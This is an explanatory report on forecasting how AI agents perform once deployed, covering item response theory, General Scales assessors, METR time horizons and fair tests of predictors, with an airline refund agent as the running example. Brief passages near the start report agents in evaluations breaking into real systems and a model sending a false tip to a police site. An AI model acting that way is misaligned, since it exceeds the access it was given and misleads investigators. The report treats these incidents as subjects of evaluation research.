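The search covered 481 million records, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*. Dividing four by 481 million wouldn't give a useful failure rate, because an agent can break into a real system only in runs where it has access to one. The same outside partner built the evaluations that produced all four incidents, so the incidents provide less evidence about other settings than four independent ones would.

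Two independent searches can give a rough idea of how many failures both have missed. Suppose one reviewer finds 30 wrongful refunds in the airline's records and another finds 20, including 15 that the first had found. The first reviewer caught three quarters of the second's cases. If that share holds for all wrongful refunds, there are about 40. The two reviewers have found 35 of them, so both have missed about five. The estimate will be too low if both tend to overlook the same kind of case.

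Complaints give a more distorted picture, because some mistakes benefit the customer. Imagine 10,000 conversations in which the agent wrongly refuses 100 refunds and wrongly grants another 100. If 40 of the refused customers complain and nobody reports an undeserved refund, the airline will believe that its agent is too strict. A random sample of 300 conversations would contain, on average, three of each mistake. That is far fewer cases than the complaints reveal, but the sample wouldn't systematically favour either kind.

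### Weak systems or poor integration

People often explain disappointing field results by saying that the model is good enough but has been badly connected to their work. METR takes this possibility seriously. Better instructions might fix many of the problems with style and project standards that led maintainers to reject code, since a new employee would also break a project's rules if nobody explained them.

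Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues (2026), in *Deployment-Relevant Alignment Cannot Be Inferred from Model-Level Evaluation Alone*, give the example of two clinics that use the same model to answer questions about drug interactions. One passes each question to the model and returns the first answer. The other requires the model to ask about the patient's history, allergies and current medicines first. The second clinic may get much safer advice, and no test of the model alone could predict the difference.

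But good integration doesn't help every model equally. Vishwarupe and colleagues tested four scaffolds with three models in 180 conversations. One scaffold included an instruction to help users check the model's answers. It raised one model's score for doing so to the maximum and had no effect on another's. A disappointing result in use may therefore come from a particular combination of model and scaffold rather than from either one alone.

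A system's surroundings can also make it look better than it is. The false tip did little harm because the police site filed it as spam, but the spam filter didn't make the model any less likely to send one. On a site without a good filter, the same tip could have wasted investigators' time. Anthropic has since switched off live internet access in its internal tests, so a fall in such incidents there wouldn't by itself show that the models behave better.

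To decide today, the airline may not need to know why the system failed, because customers receive the wrong refund whatever the cause. The cause matters more for predicting what will happen next, because a missing policy document is quick to supply, while a model that misreads the policy may need replacing.

To separate the effects of poor integration from those of the model's own limits, the airline could keep the model fixed and improve the integration. METR could similarly extend its study by giving the same models each project's style rules and a round of comments from the maintainers. If the acceptance rate rose to 68%, the rate for human-written changes, poor integration would explain most of the gap. If the changes followed the rules but still didn't fix the bugs, the models' own limits would be a more likely explanation.

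<!-- Editor's note: parts of the brief are missing because none of this section's pages covers them: the International AI Safety Report's detailed account of the gap between tests and use, the medical and other field studies it cites, the design and figures of METR's 2025 developer trial, and its 2026 follow-up. The sepsis study is reported second-hand through Mondal and Bhardwaj, and Anthropic's October review through press accounts. If pages are found, the field studies belong after the opening paragraph, and the trial's figures and follow-up belong under "Whether the agent saves time". -->

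## Predicting success on tasks not yet tried

In the earlier example, the airline's agent correctly handled 95% of simple refund requests and 50% of difficult ones, or 77% overall when 40% of requests were difficult. That average is a good forecast of next month's overall success rate if the mix of requests stays the same, but it underestimates the agent's chance of success on a simple request and overestimates it on a difficult one. If the airline could tell the two kinds apart beforehand, it could send the difficult requests to its staff.

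Separate forecasts also get a better Brier score. In the reliability study's version of the score, where higher is better, forecasting 77% every time scores 0.82, while forecasting 95% or 50% depending on the task scores 0.87. In that study, the most accurate agents' own confidence ratings did no better than a constant forecast. Researchers therefore base forecasts on the agent's past results and what they know about the new task, rather than on the agent's confidence ratings.

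### Ability minus difficulty

Item response theory, which comes from the study of exams, gives every test-taker an ability and every question a difficulty on the same scale. In its simplest form, the Rasch model, the chance of success depends only on the gap between ability θ and difficulty b:

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − b))

If the two are equal, the chance is 50%. The gap between them is in log-odds, the scale Hardy and colleagues used for their reliability estimates.

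*CWE-bench* (2026) fits this model to agents that each tried 250 computer security tasks four times. On the task of median difficulty, the predicted chance of success is 77%, 61% or 42%, depending on the agent's tier. If the median difficulty is set to 0, the top tier's ability is ln(0.77 / 0.23), or 1.21. On a harder task with a difficulty of 1.5, its chance is 1 / (1 + e^0.29), or 43%. The same calculation for the other tiers gives:

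| Tier | Ability | Median task | Task with difficulty 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top | 1.21 | 77% | 43% |
| Middle | 0.45 | 61% | 26% |
| Bottom | −0.32 | 42% | 14% |

In this model, the difficulty of 1.5 is estimated from how other agents did on the task. The formula can therefore predict how a new agent will do on an old task, but not how any agent will do on a task that none has tried. *Predicting Task Difficulty Without Rollouts* (2026) reports that the Rasch model gave a success a higher probability than a failure 93.7% of the time. That figure measures how well the model describes results already observed. The estimated difficulty also reflects faults in the test, so a task with a wrong answer key looks very hard.

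The Rasch model also assumes that the same tasks are hard for every agent. *Machine Psychometrics* (2026) describes a common extension that adds a number for how sharply each task separates strong agents from weak ones. The extension still gives a stronger agent the better chance on every task, but real agents often differ in what they are good at.

To predict success on an untried task, researchers need to estimate its difficulty from its content. Ge, Kryvosheieva and Fried (2026), in *Agent psychometrics*, use language models to extract features of coding tasks from sources such as the problem statement, the existing code, the tests and the correct solution. They describe each agent by its model and its scaffold. This method suits a benchmark designer, who has the solution, but an airline that wants a forecast for tomorrow's request has only the request and its own records.

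### Eighteen ratings for each task

Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025), in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, rate what a task demands before any system tries it. Their method works as follows:

1. Rate each question from 0 to 5 or more on 18 scales, using a written rubric for each. Eleven cover capabilities such as logical reasoning or understanding other people's minds, five cover fields of knowledge, and two cover how unusual the question is and how long it takes. A further number records how hard the answer is to guess.
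2. Run the system on a large set of rated questions. Zhou and colleagues used 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks, and GPT-4o did the rating.
3. For each scale, plot the system's success rate against the level of demand, using only questions where no other demand is higher. The level at which it succeeds half the time is its ability on that scale. Llama-3.1-405B has an ability of 4.3 in natural science. The 18 abilities form the system's profile.
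4. Train a second model, the assessor, to predict from a question's ratings whether this system will answer it correctly.
5. Rate a new question and feed its ratings to the assessor.

The profile helps explain a forecast. In an example with four scales, a system has abilities of 1, 2, 4 and 2, and a task has demands of 0, 4, 1 and 0. The system will probably fail, because its second ability is two levels too low. Unlike in item response theory, the abilities don't depend on which other systems took the test.

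Ratings are useful only if different raters would give similar ones. Five people rated a sample of questions and then agreed on a joint rating for each. GPT-4o's ratings had an average correlation of 0.86 with these joint ratings.

Zhou and colleagues tested the assessors on 15 language models, the strongest of which was OpenAI's o1. They compared the assessors with two predictors that work from the text of the question. One converts the words into numbers (embeddings), and the other is a language model trained further to make these predictions. The table gives discrimination, which is the chance that a success received a higher forecast than a failure. The calibration error, in brackets, is the average gap between the forecast probabilities and the actual success rates. The figures are averages that give more weight to more accurate models.

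| Test questions | Demand ratings | Word embeddings | Trained language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| From familiar tasks | 0.84 (0.01) | 0.81 (0.03) | 0.84 (0.04) |
| From new tasks | 0.81 (0.02) | 0.74 (0.05) | 0.79 (0.08) |
| From new benchmarks | 0.75 (0.04) | 0.48 (0.11) | 0.69 (0.12) |

The trained language model discriminates as well as the ratings on familiar tasks, but less well on new tasks and new benchmarks. On new benchmarks, the embeddings do no better than chance. Always forecasting the system's average would give a discrimination of 0.5 in all three rows, but it would also be well calibrated on familiar tasks. A low calibration error is therefore impressive only when discrimination is also good.

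A discrimination of 0.75 still means that the assessor ranks one pair in four in the wrong order. The decline was steepest for models that reason before answering. Discrimination fell from 0.85 on familiar tasks to 0.71 on new benchmarks for o1, but only from 0.88 to 0.83 for GPT-4o. Zhou and colleagues attribute part of the decline to a lack of very hard questions. This problem has probably grown, because newer models would fail even fewer of the same questions, and an assessor learns little from a system that nearly always succeeds.

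*Nature* published the study in 2026 (AlphaGalileo, *ADeLe predicts the success of AI*). In *Scales++*, another team (Bean, Seedat and colleagues, 2025) used 16 of the scales to choose a small, varied sample of questions and estimate a model's score on a whole benchmark. With 0.25% of the questions from a collection of six benchmarks, their estimates were off by 3.2 percentage points on average. That supports the idea that the ratings capture something real, but it doesn't confirm the forecasts for single questions, because errors on single questions can cancel out in a total.

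The published scales are for text, and few of the benchmarks involve acting over many steps. A refund conversation may start with a simple request and become hard only when the customer changes their story, so a rating of the opening message would understate its difficulty.

### Task length as the measure of difficulty

METR uses one number, the time a skilled person needs for the task, instead of 18. An agent's 50% time horizon is the human task length at which it is predicted to succeed half the time. The horizon measures task difficulty, and the agent may finish much faster than a person would. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. Contractors attempt most of the tasks to establish how long people need, and each agent attempts every task six times.

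METR then fits a curve to each agent's results, which Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, write as:

ln(p / (1 − p)) = α − β × log₂(t)

Here p is the chance of success, t is the human time, and α and β are numbers fitted to the agent. This is item response theory with the logarithm of human time in place of the estimated difficulty, so it can forecast success on an untried task once someone has timed a person on it. Both sides of the equation are zero when t is the 50% horizon, so the horizon is 2^(α/β).

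Take an invented agent with a horizon of two hours and a β of 0.7. Each doubling of task length lowers the log-odds by 0.7, so the agent has a 33% chance on a four-hour task and a 67% chance on a one-hour task. The same curve gives the longest task for any required success rate:

| Required chance of success | Longest task |
|---|---|
| 50% | 2 hours |
| 80% | 30 minutes |
| 99% | 76 seconds |

Marcus, in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, objects that a 50% success rate is a low bar and a poor measure of reliability. An airline that needs 99% reliability would care about the last row, but the figure there depends almost entirely on the assumed shape of the curve. METR says that measuring a 99% horizon accurately would take many more tasks, most of them very short.

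A 50% forecast can cover a mix of tasks that a model completes every time and tasks that it fails every time. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on about a third, and had mixed results on the rest. Nguyen and Fithian find the same clustering across 26 models. In 83% of cases, all of a model's attempts at a task had the same result, compared with about 60% if attempts were independent. One trial run of a new task therefore often predicts later attempts at it better than the forecast does.

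Horizons have risen quickly. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) gives about 4 minutes for GPT-4 (March 2023), 40 minutes for o1 (December 2024) and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026). METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview in May 2026, and Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* puts its horizon at 16 hours or more. METR warns that its tasks can't reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. Estimates were already imprecise for Claude Opus 4.6, whose 95% interval runs from about 5 to 66 hours. To locate a horizon precisely, METR needs tasks that the agent fails, and it had few of these left.

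The human times add further uncertainty. Nguyen and Fithian report that 29% of the 228 tasks have no valid measured time, so METR uses an expert's figure instead. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, calculates that a consistent error as large as the usual difference between people would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way. Claude Opus 4.6's horizon could then be anywhere from 5 to 28 hours. The growth rate is more certain, because the horizons' doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation of the analysis.

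Human time also predicts success better in some ranges than in others. Nguyen and Fithian fitted a curve that could bend to follow the data, and it predicted results on left-out groups of tasks better than a straight line did on all 12 of their measures. The curve is nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes, so a task that takes a person 25 minutes is hardly more difficult for an agent than one that takes 5. Many customer service requests probably fall in that range.

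### Untidy work and other fields

METR's tasks have clear instructions and a program that can check the result. METR found that agents did worse on messier tasks, and that their performance dropped substantially when people judged the work as a whole. In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin argues that the tasks are so unrealistic, and the sample of people so small and biased, that the results provide almost no evidence about replacing human workers. Witkin quotes METR's own list of ways the tasks differ from real work, including that they involve no other agents and rarely penalize a mistake heavily. These differences matter for a refund agent, which has to deal with another agent and risks a heavy penalty for a mistake in every conversation.

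OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) allows a rough comparison with real work. It gives estimated success rates for agents on research tasks inside the company:

| Estimated human work | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

A METR-style curve through the two October figures reaches 50% success at about 2.2 hours, far below the 16 hours or more that METR measured in May. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, takes this sort of gap as proof that the benchmark greatly overstates what agents can do in practice. But some of the gap may come from differences in how task length is measured. METR times people who are new to the project. If OpenAI's estimates assume a researcher who knows the project well, a newcomer would need much longer for the same task, and the two time horizons would be closer than they look.

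Naam also argues that progress on real work is much slower than forecasters expected, at least when the required success rate is 80%. In OpenAI's figures, the pace of progress depends on the success rate required. Between March and October, the task length at which the success rate is 50% rises from about 50 minutes to 2.2 hours, doubling every five months. The task length for 80% rises only from about 13 to 16 minutes. But each curve is based on two figures, and the 80% lengths are far below the shortest tasks in the data, so they are weak evidence.

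The kind of work mattered too. OpenAI's agents succeeded on 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a training run and 25% of those that involved writing code for the systems that run finished models. Differences in how long the tasks take a person could explain part of that gap, but a forecast based on length alone would give a monitoring task and a coding task of equal length the same chance of success.

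Outside software, METR found that time horizons grew at similar rates but differed greatly in length, and it expects them to vary by several orders of magnitude across all paid work. Nguyen and Fithian cite METR's work on understanding videos and a 2026 study of a broad range of economically relevant tasks, both of which found only a weak link between task length and success.

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), METR's November 2026 update, adds longer and more open-ended tasks. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that some capabilities are still growing exponentially, but models remain weaker where the work requires judgement. When models designed new tests for AI systems, METR's staff considered none of the tests useful.

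### What each method assumes about a new task

All three methods turn a new task into one or more numbers, and treat tasks with the same numbers as equally likely to succeed.

| Method | What it needs to know about the task | When the forecast fails at the airline |
|---|---|---|
| Item response theory | How other agents did on it | The request is new, so there are no results |
| General Scales | Its ratings for demands and guessability | Success depends on a demand that nobody rated |
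| Time horizon | How long a person needs | Success depends on something unrelated to length |

Two customers might send the same message, saying they booked ten hours ago by mistake and want a refund, when one is telling the truth and the other booked two days ago. Both requests get the same ratings, because no scale covers the need to check a claim against a database. If the agent never checks, it handles the honest customer correctly and the dishonest one wrongly. An assessor trained on an equal mix of such customers would forecast a 50% chance of success for each request, which is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help decide which one to pass to a person. An assessor trained only on honest customers would confidently forecast success for both.

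The time horizon would be even more misleading here. Suppose an employee needs five minutes for either request. With the same β of 0.7, the curve gives an agent with a 12-hour horizon a 99% chance of success. The step that decides the outcome, looking up the booking date, takes a person a few seconds, so it adds almost nothing to the task's length.

Testing on more tasks of the same kind wouldn't correct either forecast. The airline would have to suspect that honesty matters, label some requests by whether it does, and compare forecasts with results for each group. It could then add a scale for how much the right decision depends on an unverified claim.

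### A fair test of a predictor

Someone who already knows the results can adjust a method until it appears to predict them, so a fair test needs forecasts fixed in advance. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) revisits a forecast made on 14 January 2026 that the longest 50% horizon at the end of the year would be about 24 hours, and probably between 15 and 40. By early March, after the 12-hour estimate for Claude Opus 4.6, Cotra considered the software forecasts much too conservative. The forecast had a date and numbers, so nobody could reinterpret it afterwards. But the interval around the 12-hour estimate was wider than the whole forecast range, so the measurement was too imprecise to show how far off the forecast was. Cotra was also forecasting a trend in benchmark results, which is easier to state than a probability for each of a hundred new tasks.

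For forecasts about single tasks, the tester should also choose the ratings, the model that produces them, the scaffold, the number of attempts and the grader before the results are in, because changing any of these afterward could make the predictor look better than it is.

The tasks should come from a new source. Zhou and colleagues left out whole benchmarks, but the same team had chosen and filtered all 20. Nguyen and Fithian left out groups of tasks from a single set. Hardy and colleagues used four outside benchmarks, but only to check how the models ranked. The airline could draw a random sample from next month's requests and record a probability of success for each before the agent sees it.

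Finally, the test should include systems released after the method was finished, since a predictor may work only for the kind of model its designers studied. An assessor has to be trained on each new system's results, so the tester would run the new system on the rated questions, record forecasts for the new tasks, and only then run those tasks. OpenAI came close to this in its deployment simulation, where it fixed its forecasts of GPT-5.4's misbehaviour before looking at the results. Forecasting no change did nearly as well, so a test also needs simple baselines for comparison. For single tasks, these could be the system's average success rate, a forecast based only on how long the task takes people, and the previous model's record on similar tasks.

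The sample must be large enough to reveal errors in the predictions. If a predictor correctly gives each of 100 independent tasks an 80% chance of success, the agent will usually succeed on 72 to 88 of them. With 400 tasks, the margin shrinks from 8 percentage points to 4. Even 400 tasks are too few to check forecasts of once-in-a-thousand failures, which require the methods for rare behaviour.

If the airline's test shows that forecasts fail for dishonest customers and the airline adds the new scale, it can't use the same requests to prove that the scale works, because it added the scale in response to them. It needs another month's sample, with new forecasts recorded before the agent starts.
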